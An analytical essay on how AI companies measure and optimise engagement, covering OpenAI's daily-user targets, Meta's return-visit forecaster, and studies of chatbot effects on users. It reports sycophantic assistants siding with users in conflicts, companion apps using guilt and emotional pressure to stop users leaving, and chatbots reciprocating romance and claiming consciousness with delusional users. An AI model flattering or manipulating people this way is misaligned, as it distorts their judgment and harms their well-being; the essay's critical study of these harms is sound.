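By October, Turley was more worried. He declared a "Code Orange" and told all employees that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen," according to four people with access to the company's Slack. He wrote that the new, safer version of ChatGPT wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily active users by 5 percent by the end of the year.

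A company can reach such a goal in more than one way. If $W$ is the number of weekly users and $d$ is the average number of days a week on which each of them visits, then

$$\text{average daily users} = \frac{W \times d}{7}.$$

Suppose ChatGPT has 800 million weekly users who each visit on 3.5 days a week, which makes 400 million daily users. It could reach 420 million daily users by attracting 40 million more weekly users who visit just as often. It could also get there with no new users if existing ones visited on 3.675 days a week, or about one extra day every six weeks. Hill and Valentino-DeVries don't report which of these OpenAI had in mind.

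The goal was consistent with the August statement, which had kept daily return as a sign of usefulness, but it turned that sign into a target, the situation Goodhart's law describes. OpenAI's teams now had a reason to prefer whatever brought people back soonest, and it was clear from HH that this could include praise.

OpenAI's spokeswoman, Hannah Wong, replied that the company was building ChatGPT "to help users thrive and reach their goals," and repeated the August reasoning about return visits. The company calls its aim "healthy engagement." By then, OpenAI had made ChatGPT better at recognizing distress, and outside psychiatrists had found GPT-5 safer than GPT-4o. Altman said in mid-October that OpenAI had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues," and the company let users choose a friendlier personality.

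### The code red memo

On December 1, 2025, after Google released a strong new model in November, Altman raised OpenAI's alert level to "code red." Quartz's *Sam Altman sounds a code red warning as ChatGPT's lead narrows* reports that OpenAI uses yellow, orange and red to show how urgently it needs to improve its products. Altman told staff to postpone other projects and work on ChatGPT's speed, reliability and personalization, according to the Associated Press (2025).

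Schechner and colleagues add that Altman wanted to improve the model through "better use of user signals" and cited reaching the top of LM Arena as an example. He was asking for more of the kind of data that had contributed to the sycophancy in April. According to the article, he believed OpenAI had dealt with the worst effects and could now get the benefits. One person who worked on GPT-4o recalled that training on user signals had produced "a 'wow' bump" in daily users.

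That recollection is weak evidence about the size of the effect. It comes from one unnamed person, gives no figure, and refers to dashboards that counted daily users. GPT-4o could also handle speech and images, which presumably attracted people too. The recollection is better evidence that OpenAI's staff believed training on people's choices brought people back, and that they took the number of daily users as proof.

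A spokeswoman answered that OpenAI balances user feedback with expert review, safety systems and extensive testing, so that ChatGPT can become warmer "without it becoming overly agreeable." The company also said it had adjusted its training to keep feedback from having too much influence. Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, played down the code red, describing it as an ordinary way of "forcing company focus" (Nolan, 2025, *What OpenAI's code red will accomplish*).

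Training on more user signals could mostly teach a model to write clearer answers rather than to flatter users, if the main reward signal is strong enough or if OpenAI's new tests catch sycophantic versions before launch. Outsiders can't check this because OpenAI hasn't published the weights it gives these signals.

### Meta's forecast of engagement

*From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions* (Li, Nath and colleagues, September 2026), a paper by Meta's researchers, describes a way to predict how a change to an AI assistant will affect engagement before any user sees it. An A/B test of the assistant takes seven days and Meta can run only a few at a time, so the researchers wanted to learn which versions were worth testing.

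A classifier was trained on logs of past conversations, each marked 1 if the user started a new session within six hours of its end and 0 otherwise. The classifier is a language model that reads a conversation and the assistant's latest reply and produces a score between 0 and 1. Replies score higher when they resemble those that users returned after.

To judge a new version of the assistant, the researchers used a fixed set of 4,832 examples from real conversations. Another language model had identified moments when the quality of the reply could make a real difference to the user's progress. At each one, the researchers replaced the original reply with one written by the new version and scored the new reply with the classifier. They then subtracted the current version's average score from the new version's.

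A difference in these scores isn't yet a forecast of an A/B test, which measures a change in engagement over seven days. The team therefore added a calibration, a formula fitted to the results of earlier tests:

$$\hat\Delta = d_h \sum_{k=1}^{4} \beta_k z_k.$$

Here $\hat\Delta$ is the predicted change in engagement, $d_h$ adjusts for the length of the test, and each $\beta_k$ is the weight on a feature $z_k$ of the comparison. One feature is the difference in classifier scores. Another is whether the new version comes from a higher, lower or equal tier of model (a rough grade of capability). Meta withheld the weights and didn't list the other two features, although the paper's supplement mentions formatting density and output length.

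The system made a prediction only when its forecast was fairly stable. The researchers redrew the examples at random 10,000 times and recalculated the forecast each time. The system predicted a rise if the middle 95 percent of the results were all above zero and a fall if they were all below zero. Otherwise it made no prediction.

### Fifty-eight correct calls

Li and colleagues compared these forecasts with real results in 489 comparisons from 27 experiments. The best test is the last 113 comparisons, from eight experiments run after the team had fixed the formula. In 68 of those comparisons, the A/B test showed a clear change in engagement.

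The researchers summarized accuracy with an F1 score, which combines two measures. Precision is the share of the system's calls that were correct, and recall is the share of the clear changes that it correctly predicted. With $C$ correct calls, $P$ calls in total and $O$ clear changes,

$$F_1 = \frac{2C}{P + O}.$$

A perfect system scores 100 percent. One that makes reckless calls loses precision, while one that rarely makes a call loses recall.

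| Last 113 comparisons | Classifier alone | With calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Calls made | 72 | 75 |
| Correct calls | 24 | 58 |
| Calls in the wrong direction | 31 | 0 |
| Precision | 33.3% | 77.3% |
| Recall | 35.3% | 85.3% |
| F1 | 34.3% | 81.1% |

The calibrated system's other 17 predictions were for comparisons in which the A/B test found no clear change. This is impressive for a forecast made without showing the new version to any users.

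Most of the improvement came from adding the model's tier, which was enough to correct the direction of predictions when the two versions came from different tiers. In those comparisons, the classifier alone got the direction wrong in 31 of its 32 predictions, while the calibrated system got all 33 of its predictions right. In an earlier batch of 90 comparisons, 22 were between tiers. The classifier predicted higher engagement in all 22, but engagement fell each time.

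Li and colleagues don't explain the classifier's failure. It may have been scoring replies unlike any in its training data, or the replies may have brought people back the same afternoon but led them to use the assistant less over a week. Either way, a six-hour return was sometimes a poor guide even to engagement.

Calibration did little to improve comparisons between versions in the same tier. F1 was 66.7 percent with it and 63.0 percent without, a difference too small to be sure of. Across the two later batches, the calibrated system made 54 calls about same-tier versions, and 25 were correct. None of the other 29 was in the wrong direction, so the calls still have some value for deciding what to test first.

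Meta used the system mainly for same-tier choices, such as selecting checkpoints (versions of a model saved at different stages of training) and tuning the system prompt. The 81.1 percent figure therefore overstates how well the system worked for those choices. The team made each forecast before its A/B test began, but decided how to analyze the forecasts, including the split by tier, after it knew the results.

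### Selecting without training

Meta used the classifier's score to decide which versions of the assistant deserved an A/B test, and left launch decisions to those tests and to human reviewers. It didn't train the assistant directly to raise the score, which could have taught it odd replies that fool the classifier. Using the score only to choose among finished versions makes this less likely.

Choosing a checkpoint by its engagement score can still favor flattery, however. Suppose a team has ten checkpoints, and flattery and the engagement score have a correlation of 0.3 across them. If both follow a bell curve, the checkpoint with the highest engagement score will on average be 1.54 standard deviations above the mean for engagement and about $0.3 \times 1.54 = 0.46$ standard deviations above the mean for flattery, even though the team didn't select for flattery. If the team trains its next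 model from that checkpoint and chooses again, the effect can accumulate. OpenAI likewise chose HH from a handful of candidates, after training on thumbs-up data had already made flattery more likely.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that their target, engagement, "is not user welfare," and they warn that a system tuned toward engagement can reward needlessly long interactions. They also note that the system could screen out a version that helps a small group, such as speakers of a less common language, because helping them would barely change the average.

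### A return within six hours

The researchers acknowledge that their label doesn't distinguish people who returned because the assistant was useful from those who returned because it wasn't. A cook who gets a good marinade recipe may return that afternoon to ask about side dishes. A man whose printer still doesn't work after the assistant's advice may return within ten minutes. A commuter may open the app on every train ride out of habit.

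The balance among such people determines whether a better assistant gets a better score. In this invented example, an improved version solves half of the problems that the current version leaves unsolved:

| What happened in the session | Share who return within six hours | Current version: sessions | Current version: returns | Better version: sessions | Better version: returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
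| Problem solved | 20% | 600 | 120 | 750 | 150 |
| Problem not solved | 40% | 300 | 120 | 150 | 60 |
| Opened from habit | 70% | 100 | 70 | 100 | 70 |
| Total | | 1,000 | 310 | 1,000 | 280 |

The better version solves 150 more problems, and its return rate falls from 31 to 28 percent. If only 10 percent of people with unsolved problems came back, because the rest gave up or tried a rival, the return rate would rise from 22 to 23.5 percent. In general, the better version has a higher return rate only if people come back more often after success than after failure.

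That condition is more likely to hold over three months than over six hours because people may retry at first and leave only later, as with Bing's bug. The six-hour window also tends to capture impulsive returns, which come soonest in the model by Agarwal and colleagues. So although Turley's three-month test and Meta's six-hour label both count returns, they are likely to favor different assistants.

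Calibration doesn't solve this problem because it adjusts the forecast to match engagement over seven days, which is still short enough for retries and habits to count in an assistant's favor. If failed answers raise engagement in the A/B tests, a more accurate forecast will favor them more reliably.

A man whose printer still didn't work would probably say so at the start of his next session, but Meta's label records only that he came back.

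## Experiments on assistants that people return to

To learn what Meta's return label leaves out, researchers can give people different versions of an assistant and measure how those people fare, as well as how much they use it or want to use it again. Most such experiments have lasted minutes or weeks, and some measured only what people said they would do.

### Advice that takes the user's side

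In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested whether people prefer an assistant that says they are in the right, and how its advice affects their conflicts. They first collected 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had judged all the posters to be in the wrong. On average, 11 leading AI models sided with the poster 51 percent of the time.

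The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being one of these posters and read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the forum. In the other, 800 people recalled a real conflict and discussed it for eight rounds with one of two modified versions of GPT-4o. The preprint *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) gives the instructions, which had one version treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable."

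The table shows how the flattering replies changed people's answers compared with the disapproving ones, in points on a scale from 1 to 7. Willingness to repair the relationship combines three statements, such as "I should apologize for what happened."

| Outcome | Imagined conflict (804 people) | Imagined conflict, reply labeled as human or AI (801 people) | Real conflict (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
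| Likelihood of using the adviser again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |
| Belief in being in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |

People were more willing to return to the flattering adviser and rated its answers as better, even though it made them less willing to make up with the other person in the conflict. In an exploratory analysis of messages that participants wrote to that person, 75 percent apologized or admitted fault after a disapproving reply, compared with 50 percent after a flattering one.

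A person who is less willing to apologize isn't necessarily worse off. In the imagined conflicts, the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong, so flattery probably did make matters worse, at least for the other person. In the real conflicts, nobody knew who was at fault, because the researchers had deliberately asked for ambiguous ones, and the disapproving version condemned the user whatever had happened. Someone who had done nothing wrong might have been right not to apologize. The experiment with real conflicts therefore shows that flattery changes people's judgment, but not that it makes their judgment worse.

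The experiments also had no neutral version, because people often took neutral replies as approval. Suppose people rate their likelihood of returning at 5.3 after flattery, 5.2 after balanced advice and 4.7 after a scolding. Flattery would beat scolding by 0.6 points but balanced advice by only 0.1. No company is likely to launch an assistant that always scolds its users, so the commercial advantage of flattery may be smaller than these experiments suggest. Participants also only said they would return. The April 2025 update to GPT-4o is better evidence of whether people actually return, since employees reported that users were more likely to come back daily to the flattering version.

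Dan Jurafsky, the senior author, said that users are aware that models flatter them (Stanford, 2026). Even so, participants called the flattering model "objective" or "fair" about as often as the disapproving one. They trusted a reply less when told it came from an AI, but it changed their view of the conflict just as much, so a general suspicion of AI evidently doesn't protect people from flattery.

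### Staying after saying goodbye

In the Harvard working paper *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) measured how long people stayed. They first tested how six companion apps respond when a user says goodbye. GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with a companion, and then said it was leaving. They repeated this 200 times for each app.

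Five of the apps answered 374 of 1,000 goodbyes with emotional pressure, such as guilt or a hint that the user would miss something. The share ranged from 13.5 percent on Chai, which had earlier trained a model to pick engaging replies, to 59 percent on PolyBuzz. The sixth app, a wellness companion called Flourish, never did this, so a companion app can evidently work without it. The audit doesn't show whether the companies intended these replies. A model trained on romantic fiction might produce them without anyone asking it to.

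The researchers then had 1,161 American adults chat with a companion for 15 minutes and say goodbye. Each participant received one of six replies and could then leave or keep chatting for up to 10 minutes. Another 1,137 people read a short exchange with a similar reply and rated, from 0 to 100, how inclined they would be to stop using the app.

| Reply to the goodbye | Seconds spent afterward | Messages sent afterward | Inclination to quit the app |
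|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 16 | 0.2 | 46 |
| Says it has one more thing to tell the user | 98 | 3.6 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm and refuses to let go | 63 | 1.6 | 74 |
| Complains that the user hasn't answered | 55 | 1.5 | 60 |
| Objects that the user is leaving already | 43 | 1.0 | 48 |
| Says it exists only for the user | 42 | 0.9 | 70 |

Every kind of pressure to stay kept people chatting longer than a neutral farewell did, and the promise of one more thing kept them about six times as long. De Freitas and colleagues tested this promise again with 1,160 people who had chatted for either 5 or 15 minutes. It raised curiosity by 15 to 18 points out of 100 but had no measurable effect on enjoyment. The length of the earlier chat made no difference.

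The researchers also read 250 conversations that continued after one of the manipulative replies. In about three-quarters of them, the user repeated that they wanted to leave. Many stayed to be polite. One person, whose companion had just described grabbing them by the arm, suggested talking again "maybe after 8:00 pm." All these messages would count as engagement in a log, as they did in XiaoIce's when conversations continued past "good night."

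The experiment shows that a company can make conversations longer without making them more enjoyable. An A/B test on session length would have favored every manipulative reply over a polite farewell. Still, an extra 80 seconds is not much time, and some people may have been glad to hear what else the assistant had to say.

Tracking retention might detect the clingiest replies, because people who read them were much more inclined to quit. It might not detect the promise of one more thing, which kept people longest and made them no more inclined to quit than a neutral farewell did. But these people had read only one exchange, and might tire of the same promise if they heard it every night. De Freitas (2026), in a talk also titled *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, added that curiosity does less to make people stay when they perceive an intent to manipulate them. If so, the promise should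 work less well once people recognize it as manipulation.

A person can also come to want something more than they like it, as a smoker may crave a cigarette but barely enjoy it. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) studied this gap between wanting and liking over 20 daily sessions. They randomly assigned people to models that sought a relationship with the user or avoided one. They also varied whether the conversations were emotional or political and whether the model was personalized.

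To control how strongly a model sought a relationship, the researchers used a steering vector, a direction in the model's internal activity that corresponds to a trait. In its basic form, the method changes the activity $h$ at some layer of the model to

$$h' = h + \lambda v,$$

where $v$ is the steering vector and $\lambda$ is the dose. A positive $\lambda$ made the model seek a relationship, a negative one made it avoid one, and a larger value strengthened the effect. The researchers could therefore compare several strengths of the same trait, whereas Cheng and colleagues compared only approval and disapproval.

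People continued to want the relationship-seeking models even as they enjoyed them less. Return rates are a sign of wanting, so they may not reveal a drop in enjoyment. Suppose a user's enjoyment falls from 8 to 5 out of 10 over a month, while the desire to come back stays at 7. The user might still visit just as often, and the company would see no change in its return rates.

### A diet chatbot that people used slightly more

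*When LLMs Can't Help* (Li, Balloccu and colleagues, 2025) measured what people did away from the chatbot, namely how they ate. In the seven-week trial, participants logged their meals in an app and used a chatbot that summarized their diet. Of the 81 people who finished, 26 had a chatbot with prewritten messages, 27 had one that used a language model to reword the messages, and 28 had one that also offered counseling on problems such as eating under stress.

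In the trial, the rewording made no significant difference to people's diet, mood or use of the chatbot. Before the trial, the researchers had shown pairs of messages to 20 people, who preferred the reworded version about 65 percent of the time. A company that chose between versions by asking people which they liked would have launched the rewording.

People with the counseling feature did use the chatbot on more days. Their average rose from 4.9 days in the first week to 5.1 in the last, while the average for people with prewritten messages fell from 5.3 to 4.4. But this was the only significant result among nine comparisons of use. If the features had no effect and the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one such result would be

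$$1 - 0.95^9 \approx 37\%.$$

The chatbot also offered counseling every Friday to people who had the feature, which could have brought some of them back for an extra day. Li and colleagues conclude that the language-model features didn't reliably raise engagement.

The evidence of benefit was no better. Only one of 18 comparisons of diet was significant, and none of the comparisons of mood was. Some people found the counseling generic or counterproductive. One objected that a message presenting snacking as a way to give the body energy could encourage the habit they were trying to break.

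The trial was too small to rule out a useful effect. By the $16/d^2$ rule, a trial with groups of 27 can reliably detect only effects of at least about 0.77 standard deviations, more than ten times the improvement people got from leaving Facebook for six weeks. Participants also received vouchers and instructions to use the chatbot at least five times a week, so their use wasn't entirely voluntary. The chatbot used a small language model from 2024, and a current assistant might give much better advice. The trial suggests only that liking a message and using a chatbot slightly more often didn't bring a large improvement in diet.

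### Frequent use and well-being

Researchers can also ask whether people who use an assistant more do better, rather than comparing versions of it. Van Swearingen, Hull and colleagues did this in *Functional outcomes and naturalistic engagement with a purpose-built conversational AI* (2026), which followed 1,284 new users of Ash, a chatbot designed for mental health support. Users answered a few questions when they joined and again four weeks later. Their average life satisfaction rose from 4.96 to 5.46 out of 10, and their average sleep rating from 4.38 to 5.02. They also left home slightly more often and were happier with their relationships.

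The study had no comparison group. People often look for help when they feel unusually bad, and many would feel better a month later even without getting any. The average improvement is therefore weak evidence that Ash helped.

To see whether heavier users improved more, the researchers fitted models of the form

$$Y_4 = a + bY_0 + cU + \varepsilon,$$

where $Y_0$ and $Y_4$ are a user's scores at the start and after four weeks, $U$ is the amount of use, and $\varepsilon$ is whatever the model doesn't explain. For life satisfaction and days of use, $c$ was 0.027. If two people started with the same score and one used Ash on ten more days, the model predicts that this person would end up 0.27 points higher on the 10-point scale. Days of use explained about 1 percent of the variation that remained after accounting for starting scores.

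The number of sessions and total minutes were related to improvement in much the same way, but the number of messages wasn't significantly related to any of the four measures of daily life. Van Swearingen and colleagues infer that returning regularly may matter more than talking at length, and suggest that encouraging regular use may be the better strategy. The results for minutes make this less convincing, because total minutes explained 0.86 percent of the remaining variation in life satisfaction, almost as much as the 1.05 percent for days of use.

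The study also can't show that frequent use caused the improvement. People who were already recovering may have had more energy to open the app, and the sample includes only people who answered the later questionnaire in the app. This selection can create a link between use and improvement even if the app does nothing.

For example, suppose 100 people use an app daily and 100 use it occasionally, and half of each group feel better after a month for unrelated reasons. All the daily users answer the second questionnaire. Most of the occasional users who feel better have stopped opening the app, so only 10 of them answer, compared with 30 of those who don't feel better. The survey would then show improvement in 50 percent of daily users but only 25 percent of occasional users. A different pattern of dropout could also hide a real benefit.

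The people in the study used Ash on 17.7 of the 28 days, compared with 12.4 for a random sample of users still active in the fourth week. Van Swearingen and colleagues acknowledge these problems. They also disclose that two of them work for Ash's developer, a third received a stipend from it, and the fourth reports compensation or funding from it. Reassuringly, users didn't become more likely to believe they had special abilities, a belief that a flattering chatbot might encourage. But this result rests on one question, and users whose beliefs had become seriously distorted might not have answered it.

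*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by OpenAI and MIT that found the opposite relation between use and well-being. Among 981 people who used ChatGPT for four weeks, those who used it more each day tended to be lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it at the end, and to socialize less with other people.

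In this trial, the researchers randomly assigned people to text or voice and to different kinds of conversation, but people chose how much to use ChatGPT. Heavy use may have left people with less time for friends. Lonely people may also have turned to the chatbot for company, or a breakup during the month may have increased both loneliness and use. Adjusting for loneliness at the start wouldn't remove the effect of a breakup two weeks later.

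Researchers could test the effect of use by paying a random group to use a chatbot less, as they have done with social media. Without such a test, it would be inconsistent to accept the Ash result as evidence that frequent use helps but dismiss the ChatGPT result as correlation, or the reverse. Both results could be partly right, since an app designed for mental health may affect people differently from a general assistant.

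### Romantic messages and long conversations

Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, studied 391,562 messages from the chatbot logs of 19 people. The participants, or in some cases their families, shared the logs and reported psychological harm from the chatbot use. All of the logs showed signs of delusional thinking. Some users believed they had made great scientific discoveries, and many believed that the chatbot was conscious. One user died by suicide while messaging with the chatbot.

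The researchers used a language model to label the messages, then estimated how many more messages usually followed each kind. In simplified form, their model was

$$\log R = a + bX + cr + \varepsilon.$$

Here $R$ is the number of messages left in the conversation, $X$ is 1 if the current message expresses romantic interest and 0 otherwise, and $r$ is the message's relative position in the conversation. Because the model uses the logarithm of $R$, a $b$ of 0.69 would mean that twice as many messages follow. When either the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages. Messages in which the chatbot claimed to be conscious also predicted longer conversations.

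The result mostly shows that romantic messages are more common in long conversations. When two messages have the same relative position, the one with more messages after it belongs to a longer conversation. For example, at the halfway point, a conversation of 20 messages has 10 left and one of 200 has 100 left. Romance may have lengthened the conversations, or people who were already attached to the chatbot may have been more likely both to declare their love and to stay for hours.

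The chatbots may have helped prolong the conversations. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to do the same within its next three messages. The experiments by De Freitas and colleagues also show that emotional appeals can keep people in a conversation, at least briefly. But a chatbot that responds to affection may be following the user's lead, so the order of the messages doesn't show that the chatbot prolonged the conversation. The paper's data therefore don't establish its conclusion that relational themes "promoted extremely long conversations".

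The selection of participants also limits the study. Many came from a support group for people harmed by chatbots, and the researchers excluded logs that showed no evidence of delusions. The sample therefore can't show how often romantic conversations go wrong, because it leaves out people who flirt with a chatbot for hours and are fine. It also can't show whether people with delusions talk longer than others. The language model's labels are somewhat uncertain too, since they matched the majority of human raters' labels on 78 percent of the messages the raters checked. The logs do establish that some people use a chatbot very heavily while it does them no good, or while they are being seriously harmed.

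### Where engagement and benefit agree

These studies can be sorted by how engagement, or the desire for it, related to how people fared:

| Relation | Case | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Rose together | More days of Ash and better daily functioning | A weak correlation among users who stayed |
| No clear relation | Counseling in the diet chatbot and healthier eating | A small randomized trial |
| No clear relation | Pressure to stay after a goodbye and enjoyment | Randomized experiments lasting minutes |
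| Moved apart | Wanting a relationship-seeking model and liking it | A randomized experiment over 20 sessions |
| Moved in opposite directions | Willingness to return to a flattering adviser and to repair a conflict | Randomized experiments on stated intentions |
| Moved in opposite directions | Heavy use of ChatGPT and social well-being | A correlation within a randomized trial |
| Occurred with severe harm | Very long conversations and delusions | Logs from 19 selected people |

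Use and benefit clearly rose together in only one study, and that study can't show cause. The randomized experiments are better at showing cause, but most tested features likely to raise engagement without raising benefit. Researchers who study flattery and guilt are more likely to find harmful engagement than those who study better spreadsheet help.

A return visit should be most informative when someone has a recurring task and can easily switch to another assistant, but none of these studies tested that situation. A company could randomly give accountants one of two versions of an assistant for a few months, then measure how often each group returned and how many errors an independent reviewer found in its work. If the group with fewer errors also returned more often, and this result was repeated with other versions and tasks, the company would have good reason to use return rates as a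 proxy for the assistant's value in that kind of work, but not in giving advice about a quarrel.

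## Commitments, laws and measures meant to replace engagement

In *Claude's Constitution*, which Anthropic published in January 2026 and uses to train its Claude models, Askell and Carlsmith write that Claude should be engaging only in the way that a trusted friend is. We return to such friends because they "provide real positive value in our lives," not out of compulsion. A return rate doesn't record why people come back, so Anthropic would need another measure to know whether Claude meets this standard.

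### Promises about time and dependence

Askell and Carlsmith apply a similar test to dependence. Claude shouldn't encourage excessive engagement or reliance that isn't in a person's interest, and reliance is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it, which is fine, but someone who has said they want to become a better programmer needs a different kind of help. If a person relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can give it while showing that it cares about the person having other support too.

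This is close to the standard that Kleinberg and colleagues used when they treated a person's reflective preferences as the real ones. It's hard to apply during a conversation because the model has to guess what someone would endorse later. For example, Ben might sincerely tell Claude that he needs to talk his decision through once more.

The constitution also expresses the hope that people will leave their conversations feeling better off. A team that turned this into a survey question at the end of each session would probably reward flattery, which the constitution calls corrosive.

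According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), the company's public rules for how its models should behave include a commitment to optimize responses for user benefit and not for "revenue or non-beneficial time-on-site." Limiting the commitment to non-beneficial time is sensible, but OpenAI can keep it only if it knows which time is beneficial.

The rule behind this promise mostly concerns what a model may aim for. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) forbids the assistant to pursue revenue or sell upgrades for their own sake. In its example, a user who is short of money asks about upgrading from the free plan, mainly for quick coding hints and help with emails, and the approved reply explains that the free plan may be enough. Anyone can check whether ChatGPT gives such replies, but it's much harder to check how OpenAI chooses among finished models. OpenAI can still choose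 a model because people come back to it, even if the model has no goal of keeping them around.

In October 2026 OpenAI reorganized the Model Spec around five values, including human agency. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes this value as strengthening people's ability "to understand, choose and act for themselves." If OpenAI measured success by that ability, it would have to count some return visits as failures, such as those of a user who can no longer write a simple email without help.

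The new version also addresses the objection that measures other than engagement are paternalistic. In a passage quoted in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI criticizes both models that optimize for immediate approval and models that privately decide what someone "really" wants. If a user is about to send an angry email, the model can mention that they might regret it, but the user decides. Mowshowitz thinks the new Spec is similar to the old one in philosophy and practice, and complains that many of its new examples have obvious answers. That would be a serious weakness in guidance on dependence, where many cases are hard. For example, a student who asks for an essay outline every week may be learning how to plan an essay or forgetting how.

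OpenAI is more prescriptive for teenagers than for adults. Its *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) commits the company to encouraging offline relationships and putting safety first, even when it conflicts with other goals.

Both companies acknowledge that their models don't always behave as these documents describe. *SpecEval* (2025), a study of how well models follow their developers' published rules, also finds significant gaps. OpenAI lists several causes, including training that accidentally teaches behavior contrary to the Spec. It has released a set of test scenarios for checking compliance and reports broad improvement over time. The scenarios can detect a model that flatters its users, but they don't test whether OpenAI judges its product by the number of daily users.

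### Fifty percent more messages

OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (June 2026) presented growth in use as showing "how AI is benefiting a large swath of humanity." It reported that six months after signing up, people sent 50 percent more messages a day than when they started and had tried twice as many kinds of task. The number of weekly users had grown on every continent since July 2023, fastest in Africa and Asia.

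These figures describe engagement. Suppose someone uses an assistant for four tasks a day and sends five messages about each. If they come to trust it with two more tasks, their daily total rises from 20 messages to 30. It also rises to 30 if they still have four tasks but need seven or eight messages to finish each. A count of messages can't distinguish the two cases, but OpenAI had written in August 2025 that it cared more about whether people had done what they came for.

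The number of tasks seems more informative, because people who keep finding new uses for an assistant are probably benefiting from it. However, OpenAI counted how many of 53 capability categories a person had ever used, so the count could never fall. A user who tried four categories in the first month and later tried four more, once each and without success, would have doubled their total.

The 50 percent figure also depends on who is in the sample. OpenAI took 0.1 percent of the accounts opened between mid-October 2025 and the start of May 2026 and followed them until the end of May, so only people who joined by about the end of November could have reached six months. According to the report's note on methods, the sample excludes people who sent no messages at the start. The note doesn't cover how the average treats people who quit later, which could change the result a great deal. If two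 people begin with ten messages a day, and one quits while the other rises to 15, use is up by 50 percent among those who stayed but down by 25 percent across both.

The regional figures are better evidence of access, which is valuable. OpenAI found the fastest relative growth in countries with lower scores on the Human Development Index, which combines income, education and life expectancy, and it says its free and low-cost plans played some part. People who couldn't afford a tutor or a lawyer can now ask an assistant. But relative growth is easiest from a small base, and access to advice doesn't guarantee that people benefit from taking it.

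### What different ways of charging reward

A company's promises are easier to believe when its income doesn't depend on breaking them. OpenAI's chief financial officer argues in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (Friar, 2026) that the company's income should grow with the value it delivers. She lists subscriptions, usage fees and advertising as sources of income, and expects some customers to pay for outcomes in the future.

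These arrangements reward different behavior. Suppose a user has 20 problems a month, and one version of an assistant solves each problem in two answers while another needs four. Each answer costs the company one cent to produce. With invented prices, the company's monthly earnings from this user, after the cost of the answers, would be:

| How the company charges | Two answers per problem | Four answers per problem |
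|---|---|---|
| $20 subscription | $19.60 | $19.20 |
| 3 cents per answer | $0.80 | $1.60 |
| Advertisements worth 2 cents per answer on average | $0.40 | $0.80 |
| 10 cents per solved problem | $1.60 | $1.20 |

With a subscription, the company earns more from the quicker assistant. It earns the most from a subscriber who keeps paying but never asks anything. With usage fees or advertisements, it earns more from the slower assistant, unless more than half of that assistant's users leave. Business customers who pay by usage may well leave because they watch their bills, but people who see advertisements on a free plan have no bill to watch.

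Friar writes that spending by developers and businesses that build on OpenAI's models grows "in direct proportion to outcomes delivered." Usage fees don't track outcomes that closely, because a customer whose first attempt fails pays for both attempts. Charging per solved problem would tie spending more closely to outcomes, but the company and the customer would have to agree on when a problem is solved.

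She also reports record numbers of daily and weekly users, and writes that as products move "from novelty to habit," use becomes more persistent and income more predictable. This is an ordinary observation for a finance chief, but she treats habit as good for the business whether or not it's good for the user. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in users coming back. Askell and Carlsmith call Claude central to the company's commercial success, which they regard as important to its mission.

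In January 2026, five months after Turley had declined to rule out advertisements, OpenAI announced that it would test them in ChatGPT in the United States (*Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT*, 2026). The test would cover the free plan and Go, which costs $8 a month, but not more expensive plans. OpenAI promised that advertisements wouldn't influence ChatGPT's answers and added, "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT."

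This is a clear promise about time, but the advertisements appear below answers, so the room for them depends on the number of answers. An assistant that spread its advice over four short replies would create more room than one that gave it all at once, even if both took ten minutes. OpenAI could design answers this way and still keep its promise, though nothing in its announcements indicates that it does. The principles don't mention return visits either, although each visit brings another chance to show an advertisement.

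*OpenAI's New Business Model*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, asks how users could trust a model that a company had trained to generate advertising revenue. OpenAI's promise of independent answers rules out such training, but advertising might still affect which model the company launches. If two versions answer equally well but one attracts more questions about shopping, that version earns more, even though advertisers haven't influenced its answers.

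Chatbot advertising may also reward something other than long conversations. OpenAI planned to show an advertisement only when a sponsored product was relevant to the conversation, and not near topics such as mental health or politics. OpenAI's *Expanding access to AI with ChatGPT Ads* cites an online retailer whose campaigns returned three times what it spent on them. An advertiser who judges campaigns by sales gains much more from a user who is about to buy something than from one who has a long conversation about loneliness. The incentive is therefore to bring people closer to a purchase. This helps users who need the product, but the incentive is a poor reason to suggest it to them.

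OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* reports that, by March 2026, the pilot had not affected measures of consumer trust and people rarely dismissed the ads. The trust result is reassuring if the measures are good, but the low dismissal rate is weak evidence because most people don't use such controls on social media either.

### Rules for chatbots

California has passed a law on companion chatbots, and the US Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into chatbots in 2025. Lawmakers who want to limit harmful engagement face the same measurement problem as the companies.

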